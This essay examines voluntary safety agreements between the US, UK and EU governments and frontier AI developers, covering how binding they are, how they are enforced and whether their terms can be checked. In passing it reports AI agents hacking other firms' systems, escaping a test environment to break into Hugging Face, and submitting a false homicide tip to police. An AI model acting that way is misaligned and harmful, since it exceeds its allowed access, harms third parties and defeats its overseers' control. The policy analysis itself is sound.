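# Voluntary agreements between governments and frontier AI developers, and whether they come to serve the industry

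## The agreements made since 2023 and why governments chose them

In a voluntary agreement with a government, an AI company promises to test its models for danger, disclose what it finds or let auditors in, although no statute requires it to. The United States and the United Kingdom have made such agreements since 2023, sometimes together with other states, and both have used them to examine the most capable AI models before their public release. Critics expect the agreements to increasingly serve the companies' interests. Defenders see them as a quick, adaptable tool that can later become law, and some think they work better than law.

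A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. Which companies qualify changes as models improve. In July 2023 the Biden administration set the threshold at models more powerful than any yet released. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2, which have long since fallen behind, as examples of what a new model would have to surpass.

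A *voluntary commitment* is a promise that a company makes to a government, or at a government's request, with no statute requiring it. Some agreements are *memorandums of understanding*, signed documents in which two parties state what they intend to do, normally without creating a legal duty. A *safety framework* is a company's own published policy on which model capabilities would trigger which safeguards.

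### What governments fear, and who holds the information

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Rishi Sunak (2023), then Britain's prime minister, warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical and biological weapons. He also listed terrorism, cyber-attacks, fraud, disinformation and child sexual abuse, and ended with the danger he thought least likely, that people could lose control of AI altogether. The American list of July 2023 overlaps with his. The US government asked companies to check whether their models could help people make weapons or find and exploit software flaws, whether the models could control physical equipment or copy themselves, and whether they showed bias or discrimination.

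One of these fears has since come true on a small scale. By September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had hacked into other companies' systems, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Governments know less about these dangers than the companies do. Before release, a model exists only on its developer's machines. Its weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, are a trade secret, and in the 2023 commitments companies promised to guard them as closely as their most valuable intellectual property. That promise protects the public against theft of the weights, but it also keeps them from outsiders who would need to study them. Sunak said that only the organisations developing AI were then testing its safety, and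 that the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". He added that even the developers do not always understand what their models could become capable of.

Buying the finished product does not close the gap, because its safeguards hide part of what the model can do. Testers therefore want a version without them. According to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, developers frequently give American government testers models with reduced safeguards or none. Only the developer can supply such a version, so a government that has no power to demand it has to ask for it.

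### The main agreements

Two public testing bodies appear in the table below. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The US centre, part of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026.

| Date | Agreement | Parties | Content |
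|---|---|---|---|
| July and September 2023 | The 2023 commitments | The Biden White House; Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in July; eight more companies in September | Eight promises, including internal and external testing before release and public reports on each major model |
| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley testing arrangement | Ten countries and the European Union; nine companies, counting Google DeepMind with Google | Governments and companies work together on testing new models before and after release |
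| 21 May 2024 | The Seoul commitments | Announced by the British and South Korean governments; 16 companies at first | Each company publishes a safety framework and holds back any model whose risks it cannot keep below its own thresholds |
| August 2024, revised and extended in May 2026 | Testing agreements with the US centre | OpenAI and Anthropic; from May 2026 also Google, Microsoft and xAI | The centre gets access to models before release |
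| February and July 2025 | UK memoranda with single companies | The British government with Anthropic (February) and OpenAI (July) | Cooperation on AI in public services and on security research with UK AISI |
| 3 August 2026 | US testing framework | The Trump White House; developers that choose to take part | Companies share previews of powerful new models with the government |
| 29 September 2026 | The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord) | President Trump; Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board |

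The signatories vary considerably between agreements. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced the second American round, which added firms such as Adobe, IBM and Salesforce. Sunak had invited China to the Bletchley summit, but the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on the testing arrangement, does not list China as a party. Six months later, the Chinese company Zhipu.ai signed in Seoul, as did G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft's chief executive attended the 2026 ceremony for the Accord but did not sign.

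OpenAI and Anthropic made their testing agreements with the US centre under Biden. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, both companies later renegotiated them to fit the priorities of Trump's AI Action Plan, the policy programme his administration published in July 2025. By the article's count, five major American laboratories now take part, and Meta is not one of them.

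Outsiders know least about the testing framework of August 2026. It stems from a June 2026 executive order that asked companies to show the government powerful new models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework covers the models' hacking capabilities, according to Stanciuc (2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House announced that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

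### Why governments did not legislate first

The Biden administration's most plainly stated reason was speed. The companies could start at once, while an executive order was still being prepared and a law was further off. Officials called the commitments "an important bridge to government action", and the companies intended them to stay in effect until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

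The White House also had little reason to wait for a law, because there was no majority in Congress for one. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* reported in July 2023 that the Senate had not started looking for consensus and that its majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was planning a crash course on AI for his colleagues. Three years later, Congress was still considering a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). As of May 2026, it had also not passed any of the draft bills that would give the US centre a permanent legal basis.

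Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate" because nobody could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute answered the same day, in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), that this was too bleak and passed over years of research into how AI works and how to reduce its risks. Sunak's point seems strongest against a law that prescribes technical safeguards, because it could easily prescribe the wrong ones. It is much weaker against a law that only gives inspectors a right to see the model, because inspections are meant to find out what is not yet known. Sunak's own complaint that AI companies were marking their own homework is a good argument for such inspections.

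Governments also lacked people who could inspect the models. Sunak pointed to £100 million for a government taskforce, and the new British institute's first milestone was to have its tests ready for the models due in 2024. An agreement let officials learn to inspect real models with the companies' help. This reason is now weaker, at least in the United States, where the centre had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026.

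Competition with other states was another reason to choose voluntary agreements. Techzine's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI allow the government to test AI models* explains that the Trump administration wanted to keep strict oversight from slowing innovation, partly to hold the American lead over China. At the signing of the Accord, Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." Sunak also wanted Britain to compete for jobs and investment, but he expected leadership in safe AI to attract them. He argued against early regulation both because of uncertainty and because he presumed that government should encourage innovation, not stifle it. A voluntary agreement can also include companies outside a country's legal reach. No British or Korean law could easily have governed how Zhipu.ai trains its models in China, but the company could sign the Seoul text.

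Urgency and inexperience justify starting with an agreement, but these reasons weaken each year as officials gain time and skill. Rivalry with China and deadlock in Congress could last indefinitely, so a government that uses them to justify voluntary agreements may never decide that a law is due.

The American texts show some movement in that direction. In 2023 the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the Accord's signatories as writing that "over time, it may make sense" to turn its steps into law. But between the two documents, voters replaced a president who wanted legislation with one who speaks of corporate self-policing, so the softer wording does not by itself show that the companies caused the change.

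### Why companies sign

The companies mostly cite trust and expertise as their reasons for agreeing. In the 2023 text they accepted that thorough red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weak points, is essential for successful products and public confidence. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said of the 2026 testing agreement that the US centre's technical and national security expertise complements the company's own tests.

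The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* includes statements collected for the Seoul summit. Anna Makanju of OpenAI likened the commitments to a framework her company had adopted the year before and welcomed the room they leave for changing methods as the science develops. Nick Clegg of Meta looked forward to "continued streamlining of international initiatives". A company that already has a safety framework can promise to publish one with little extra effort, and the same promise then applies to less careful rivals.

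Government support may also make it legally safer for competitors to talk to each other. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary on the 2023 commitments, Ee and O'Brien suggested that White House support for sharing safety information could ease worries that antitrust law forbids it. Those worries remain. The Accord's signatories promise to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

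These statements were all made for publication, so they are poor evidence of motive. Critics suspect that companies also sign so they can tell legislators a statute is unnecessary, a reason they would be unlikely to give in a press release.

### The dispute

Within weeks of the first commitments, Ee and O'Brien summarized the disagreement neutrally, writing that such promises might become "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

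Many who welcomed the agreements expected laws to follow. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), called the 2023 commitments a valuable first step that must lead to binding regulation. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said in the Seoul press release that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany the voluntary ones. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, thought the Seoul commitments helped lay a foundation for national regulation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to speed up the development of shared standards and help the public judge whether a company was doing enough. On this view, an agreement is a trial run in which companies and officials find out which tests are useful, and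 legislators later write what worked into law.

The opposing view starts from who takes part. *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (Axios, 2023) reported that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of three civil society representatives at the Bletchley summit, praised the testing pledges but also warned of entrenching "a handful of private actors". A government that depends on a company's goodwill for access has reason not to annoy it. Critics expect the effects to accumulate as each renewal loosens the wording, governments interpret old promises more leniently, and the agenda moves toward what the companies already want. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) gave "police yourselves" as the last item in its summary of the Accord's terms.

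The events so far fit either account. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to pre-release testing of their models had not yet given the British institute access. When Computer Weekly asked the government about this for *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, a spokesperson replied that the new agreements "speak for themselves". The delay might have been the first sign that the agreements were weakening, or it might have been the ordinary trouble of setting up something new. By October 2026 Illinois required safety audits and California had created a process for validating AI auditors, both close to what the Accord promises. A defender can say that voluntary practice is turning into law as planned, while a critic can say that the states acted because the federal promises were too weak to rely on.

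Judging whether these agreements come to serve the industry takes more than a count of signatures or statutes. One would have to know what each promise required, whether the company kept it, who asked for each later change, and whether the agreement caused a law to fail. Which of these facts would differ depending on whether the critics or the defenders are right?

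## What "voluntary" means and what can still bind a company

People call an agreement voluntary because the company was free to refuse it, because the company is free to leave it, or because nothing happens if the company breaks its word. An agreement can be voluntary in one of these senses but not another. A company can freely sign a contract that a court will enforce. It can also agree to a request it felt unable to refuse, yet take on no legal duty. The table shows where six kinds of instrument fall on these three scales.

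| Instrument | Can the company refuse? | Can it leave? | What follows if it breaks its word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own safety policy | Yes | Yes, by rewriting the policy | Criticism; a deception case is possible if the policy is public |
| Public pledge | Yes, perhaps at the cost of goodwill | Yes, by withdrawing it openly | The same |
| Memorandum of understanding | Yes | Normally at any time | Normally nothing in law; the government may end the cooperation |
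| Testing contract with confidentiality terms | Yes | As the contract provides | Damages or a court order, but only for the terms that are binding |
| Code of practice under a statute | Yes | Yes, but the statute's duties remain | The company loses an easy way to prove that it obeys the statute |
| Statute | No | Only by leaving the market or falling below the law's thresholds | Fines or court orders |

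A document's terms matter more than its label. A testing contract, for example, can bind the government more tightly than the company. The enforceable part may be the confidentiality clause, which stops the government's testers from leaking the developer's secrets, while the developer keeps the right to decide which model to hand over.

An agreement with a public authority can also be fully binding. In 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring. He signed a binding agreement that required security commitments from the company, including an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. Bonta presumably got enforceable terms because OpenAI wanted his clearance, whereas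 officials who ask for voluntary commitments often have less to offer.

### How a promise gains legal force without an AI law

In the United States, voluntary commitments can bind a company mainly through consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices without an AI-specific statute. If a developer publicly promises that outsiders will test every major model and then releases one that no outsider has tested, the promise may have been misleading, and the FTC can demand documents to find out.

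Under a 1983 policy statement, to prove deception the agency must show that a company's claim was likely to mislead, that consumers who believed it were acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. If the agency wins or settles, the usual result is an order, and the company faces fines for breaking it.

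Materiality is probably the hardest part to prove for a frontier safety promise. Someone who pays for a chatbot may never have heard that its developer promised to test whether it could help someone make biological weapons, let alone have chosen the chatbot for that reason. The people harmed may not be customers. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company.

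The ban on unfair practices may fit such cases better because it does not require a broken promise. The FTC must instead show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. It has already used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to secure consumers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

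The law against deception also leaves a company free to withdraw a pledge openly, because the pledge can then no longer mislead later customers. The same law gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep the next pledge vague.

### What enforcers have done so far

The FTC appears never to have brought a case against a frontier developer for breaking a safety pledge. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists earlier FTC work on other AI issues: a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition, a sweep called Operation AI Comply, and an investigation into whether ChatGPT's false outputs had damaged people's reputations.

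On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, though it had not said whether it had found any violation, according to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The demands ran to more than 50 pages each and also covered marketing materials, where an investigator would look for misleading safety claims.

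Whether the agency will go further depends partly on politics. Trump's AI Action Plan called for a review of the FTC's existing orders, to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation. As a result, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them. It could treat a broken safety pledge as a false claim. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. But he also sits on the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up to keep the United States dominant in AI.

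State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's law on deceptive and unfair practices. According to PPC Land, the complaint quotes OpenAI's stated mission that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. A court may well find that mission statement too general to be true or false.

California's suit of 16 November 2026 makes a claim that is easier to test, because it concerns existing practice and internal records can prove it right or wrong. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It cited the technical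 and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled yet. The suit, as reported, concerns OpenAI's own assurances, so even a win for California would not directly settle whether a pledge made to the White House is enforceable.

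### Is a pledge plus the FTC enough?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, regards the combination as real enforcement. It argues that because the Accord's signatories made their commitments publicly, the FTC could punish those that break them, while the industry keeps the flexibility that a prescriptive law would take away. Cato also expects the audits to find flaws before they do harm and to help courts tell recklessness from accident. In time, courts might treat the Accord as the industry's standard practice, which would extend it to companies that never signed, though Cato concedes that this would have to be decided in litigation.

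Critics can reply that vague wording leaves little to enforce. To win a deception case, the FTC has to say what would make the promise false. The Accord's signatories promise "robust" internal controls, and Cato itself asks who would decide whether the controls are robust. Sarah Myers West, a former AI adviser to the FTC who now co-directs the AI Now Institute, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by KSL, that the Accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports that the 2023 commitments included.

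Vagueness is sometimes useful. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, find that general principles cost more to enforce than specific rules but adapt better when nobody yet knows which practices work. They recommend that governments start with principles, but make them mandatory and have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply. The FTC mostly investigates after something has gone wrong, so it could not easily do that monitoring.

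Cato's view seems right for promises that can be checked. For example, a company that promised to hire an outside auditor and never did would have a hard time defending itself. The view seems much weaker for the most important promise, that the controls work.

### Investors and government buyers

Securities law offers a similar route, but for investors instead of consumers. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. A developer that misdescribed its safety testing to investors could face claims from them or from the commission. This will matter more once OpenAI and Anthropic go public, as both plan to. But the rule protects people who lose money on a security, so investors would have little to sue over if a dangerous practice never hurt the share price.

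A government can also make a company's safety promises binding by writing them into a purchase contract. If the company breaks them, the government can end the contract or sue. This works only with companies that want the government's business, and only for terms the government thought to include. A federal contract can loosen a company's other duties, because California's AI safety statute does not apply where it strictly conflicts with such a contract.

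### California's SB 53: a duty to follow one's own policy

That statute, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), attaches legal duties to the policies that companies had been writing for themselves. Its main requirement is that developers publish a safety framework and comply with it if they have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The legislators noted that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

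SB 53 requires a large developer to have a framework but lets it decide most of what goes into it, including the point at which a capability becomes too dangerous and the safeguard that must then follow. The company must keep the promises in its current framework, but it can rewrite the framework, even to weaken those promises, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

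The penalties are modest. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum is $1 million per violation, about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the central duty. An earlier version set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators also narrowed the ban on false or misleading statements about a company's safety practices to exclude statements the company made reasonably and in good faith.

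In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against models going rogue once a model reaches the high-risk level for cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex at that level without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the safeguards were needed only in narrower circumstances, but it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". Even when a statute backs a promise that a company wrote itself, unclear wording can weaken the promise, and the company is the first to interpret it.

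When California sued OpenAI in November, it relied on law older than SB 53. The state alleges a public nuisance and a breach of its Unfair Competition Law, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It seeks only $2,500 per proven violation from each defendant, but it also wants the court to order changes and take away profits. SB 53 provides only for a fine when a company breaks its framework, which may explain the choice.

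### The EU code of practice: optional signature, compulsory duties

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, those that can do many kinds of task, is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must still obey the statute behind it, the AI Act. The Act's duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, about three weeks after the code was published. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of such models, while its chapter on safety and security is only for the few that build the most advanced ones. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can prove that they comply with the Act by following the code, which should give them less paperwork and more legal certainty.

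About 26 companies signed at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI (Kroet, 2025). Anthropic also signed. No Chinese company was among the first signatories, according to TechInformed. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 names, plus xAI, which had accepted only the safety and security chapter. All the large developers that signed at the start were still listed. Accexible, a small company, was on the list in April but not in September, and the Commission gave no reason.

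Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act, as Euronews (2025) reported. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does, and xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. The Act, as passed in 2024, allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

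The American government nevertheless accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). One test of such a complaint is whether a company that refuses ends up worse off than if nobody had asked it to sign. Mostly it does not, since the Act would have applied anyway and the code only adds an easier way to comply. The complaint has some merit if regulators inspect refusers more strictly than they would have without a code. Bertuzzi reported that observers expected signatories to get lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, which could be a reward for signing or a penalty for refusing.

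### "Morally binding", and requests that are hard to refuse

When a reporter asked whether the Accord was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding, while House Speaker Mike Johnson called its commitments voluntary, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft did not sign, which suggests that companies could refuse, and neither man named a penalty for leaving or for breaking a promise. Trump's phrase puts some reputational pressure on the signatories but does not change their legal position, because a deception case would depend on what the companies told the public.

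The White House soon used stronger language. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website, the White House said notification and remediation were "not optional" and called them a national security obligation. The statement KSL quoted did not cite a law imposing that obligation.

A request is harder to classify when the government making it can hurt the company by other means. Trump signed the executive order behind the US testing framework on 2 June 2026. The order allows the government up to a month for its review, and Fortune (2026) reported that taking part would be voluntary. Under its own terms, the order cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from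 public access.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. In early July the administration cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the programme is voluntary in name only.

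The think tank is a firm critic of Trump, and it inferred OpenAI's motives. OpenAI may have shared the government's worries about what the model could do, and the think tank accepts that the controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate. Still, OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to fear that refusing would leave it worse off than if nobody had asked. No law obliged OpenAI to agree, but a company in that position is not free to refuse, and in that sense its agreement is not voluntary.

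Companies make most voluntary agreements under some pressure, even if it is only the prospect of a statute. But legislators have to pass a statute openly, it normally applies to every company of the same kind, and courts can review how officials use it. An agency that already has broad powers, by contrast, can single out one company within days. Cato praises the Accord but shares this worry, because the document does not limit what officials may do to a company that falls short. The vague wording would make it hard for the FTC to win a case, but an official could still use it to accuse a company of breaking its word.

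## What a commitment must say before anyone can check it

The vague wording that would weaken a deception case also makes it harder for anyone else, including customers, journalists and the officials who asked for the promise, to tell whether a company kept its word. Suppose a developer announces that it will have its models tested for danger. The announcement would still be true if the developer tested one minor model out of twenty, two years later, with its own staff, and told nobody the result.

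### The parts of a checkable promise

To be checkable, a commitment has to specify who will do what, on which models, and by when. It also has to state what evidence will show the result, who will verify that evidence, what happens if the commitment isn't met, and how the company may change the text or leave.

A commitment must specify who has to act, and joint promises often don't. In the Accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories agree to meet and "establish standards and best practices". If they meet for a year and agree on nothing, no single company has broken the agreement.

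Unless a commitment specifies which models it covers and what the company must do, the company can pick the models that are easiest to test, or do very little and still comply. One of the 2023 commitments combines loose and firm wording. Companies agreed to "work toward" sharing information about risks, which is almost impossible to fail at, but also to set up or join a forum for doing so, which anyone could check. Ee and O'Brien noted that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the announcement, without Amazon, Meta or Inflection.

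A commitment needs a deadline, because without one a company can always claim that it is still working on it. For safety tests, the deadline also has to be tied to a stage in the model's development or release, because a test that ends a month after release is too late to keep a dangerous model from the public.

Evidence and verification are easy to confuse. A company provides evidence when it publishes a report on its tests. An outsider verifies the report by examining the model or the records to confirm that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing important. If a company owes no evidence, the public learns of failures mainly through accidents and leaks. If the company must provide evidence but nobody verifies it, the public has only what the company chose to disclose and can't be sure that it is accurate or complete.

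A commitment also needs consequences for a model that does badly in a test and for a company that does not test at all. The 2023 commitments contain neither. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the companies did not explain how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, or whether senior staff had to see the results before deciding. The outside experts might also test an early version that the company then changes through further training. A company could therefore find a serious danger, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise as written.

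If a commitment does not set rules for changing it, a company that stops doing what it promised can say it has revised the promise. A duty to publish changes and the reasons for them, like the one in SB 53, does not prevent this, but it lets outsiders judge those reasons.

None of this helps outsiders if only a select group of companies knows the terms. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that this was the case with the testing framework of August 2026.

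### Four agreements compared

The table applies the checklist to four agreements. The British example is the memorandum OpenAI signed with the government's technology department in July 2025.

| Part | 2023 commitments | Seoul commitments | UK memorandum with OpenAI | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Each company | Each company | The department and OpenAI, mostly together | Each company; all of them jointly for standards |
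| Which models | July: models more powerful overall than the industry frontier. September: models more powerful than the company's own best | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | None in particular | "Frontier models", with no threshold |
| Doing what | Internal and external red-teaming, public reports, protection of weights and five other promises | Set risk thresholds; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot keep below them | Look for uses of AI in government and business, explore investment in infrastructure, share technical information with UK AISI | Run internal controls, a team to check them, an outside audit and a board committee |
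| By when | Tests and reports accompany major releases; most other promises have no date | Safety framework by the summit in France in February 2025 | No deadline for any safety test | No date in the original text |
| Evidence | A public report on each major model | A published framework and public updates, with exceptions for sensitive details | No public report on safety tests | Reports to the board committee, with no duty to publish |
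| Who verifies | Nobody, though outside experts join the red-teaming | Nobody in particular; each company explains what role outsiders have, if any | Nobody | An outside auditor or evaluator that the company chooses |
| Consequence | None | The company holds the model back; no penalty for a company that does not | None | The company fixes the problems it finds; no penalty for a company that does not |
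| Change or exit | Companies intend to continue until regulation covers the same issues | Companies may change their methods if they publish their reasons | Not legally binding | No rule; the steps may become law "over time" |

In the July 2023 commitments, the promises about particular models, including the promise to test them, covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means July 2023, the testing promise applies to nearly every leading model released since then. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, the promise applies only to models more powerful than any before them, and a developer that always stays slightly behind its rivals would never have to test a model under the promise.

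When eight more companies joined in September, the new text covered only models more powerful "overall" than the company's own most advanced one. That made sense for firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, which were not at the frontier and would have promised almost nothing under the July wording. But the word "overall" could exclude a small model trained for biology that is worse than the company's main chatbot at most tasks yet more useful to someone making a weapon.

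Another of the 2023 promises is even easier to keep. The companies said they would release model weights "only when intended", but, as Ee and O'Brien observed, they gave no details on how they would decide when to release them. Theft or an accidental release would break the promise, but a deliberate release would not, however reckless it was.

The commitment to public reports is the easiest part of the 2023 text to check. For each major new model, companies promised to publish the safety evaluations they had carried out and the model's important limits. Anyone can look for such a report on the day of a release, but the companies decide which releases are major and which dangerous capabilities they can responsibly discuss.

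The Seoul commitments contain the most demanding promise of the four agreements. Each company must define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and it must not develop or deploy a model if its safeguards cannot keep the risk below that point. The company accepts this restriction before it knows which model it would affect or how much money it would lose.

However, the same company sets the threshold, measures the risk and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It should seek input from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate", but it does not need their consent. A developer could choose a threshold that no model will reach for years and keep the promise without ever holding anything back. As partial protection against this, companies are supposed to explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of intolerable risk. In February 2025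 anyone could check whether a company had published its framework, but it is much harder to find out whether the company should have stopped a particular model, because most of the evidence stays inside the company.

The British memorandum combines cooperation on security with plans to use OpenAI's products more widely and to explore investment in data centres and other infrastructure. The government and OpenAI may never have meant it as a list of safety duties, so it would be unfair to fault it for lacking the details of a testing contract. But ministers can present it as progress on safety even if most of the progress is in sales and investment. To prevent this, the two sides could report on each part separately, for example by stating how many models UK AISI had examined and what access it had.

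### What the Accord asks for

The Accord has four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as it wants, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the reports.

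This design improves on the 2023 commitments in some ways. It covers training as well as public release, and it calls for an outsider to examine the company's controls, whereas in 2023 outsiders were mainly supposed to help attack the model. Bad news also goes to directors who can overrule managers in a hurry to launch. But the design leaves out transparency reports, as Myers West pointed out, and those were the evidence that outsiders could check most easily.

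It is unclear which companies the Accord addresses. Crowell & Moring point out that it purports to speak for companies that train and deploy frontier models, and that far more companies deploy models than train them. A bank that uses OpenAI's model in its customer service deploys a frontier model, but it has little need for a board committee on chemical weapons. The six signatories clearly accept the duties for themselves, but for other companies the Accord only describes what responsible companies do.

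The Accord's most concrete wording is about hacking. Companies are to have controls that ensure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this wording to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. A break-in would not by itself show that a company had broken its commitment, because the companies promise only to implement controls meant to prevent one. A company whose model broke into a hospital's computers could say that it had such controls and that they failed. The Accord also mentions monitoring "during training and deployment" but does not name evaluations, where several of the disclosed incidents began. A sensible reader would include evaluations, but a commitment written in response to those incidents could have named them.

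The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the text does not specify auditors' qualifications, what makes them independent, what methods they use, how they report or whether the public sees the results. No federal agency supervises compliance. Business Standard adds that the companies have no common government-appointed auditor or testing method. The six companies' audits may therefore not be comparable.

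### The milestones of 3 December 2026

Two months after the signing, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies, with SpaceX representing its subsidiary xAI, and set dates for parts of the Accord. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place by 31 December 2026. The signatories committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

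These milestones add deadlines, the Accord's most obvious omission. A journalist can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is, and a company without one has missed a date it accepted. The promised announcement also gives the public a document to read.

The statement sets a deadline for hiring an auditor but no date for the first audit, so a board committee that meets in January may have no outside findings to discuss. The companies also did not promise to name their auditors, so a journalist who asks and gets no answer will not know whether the company missed the deadline or is withholding the name.

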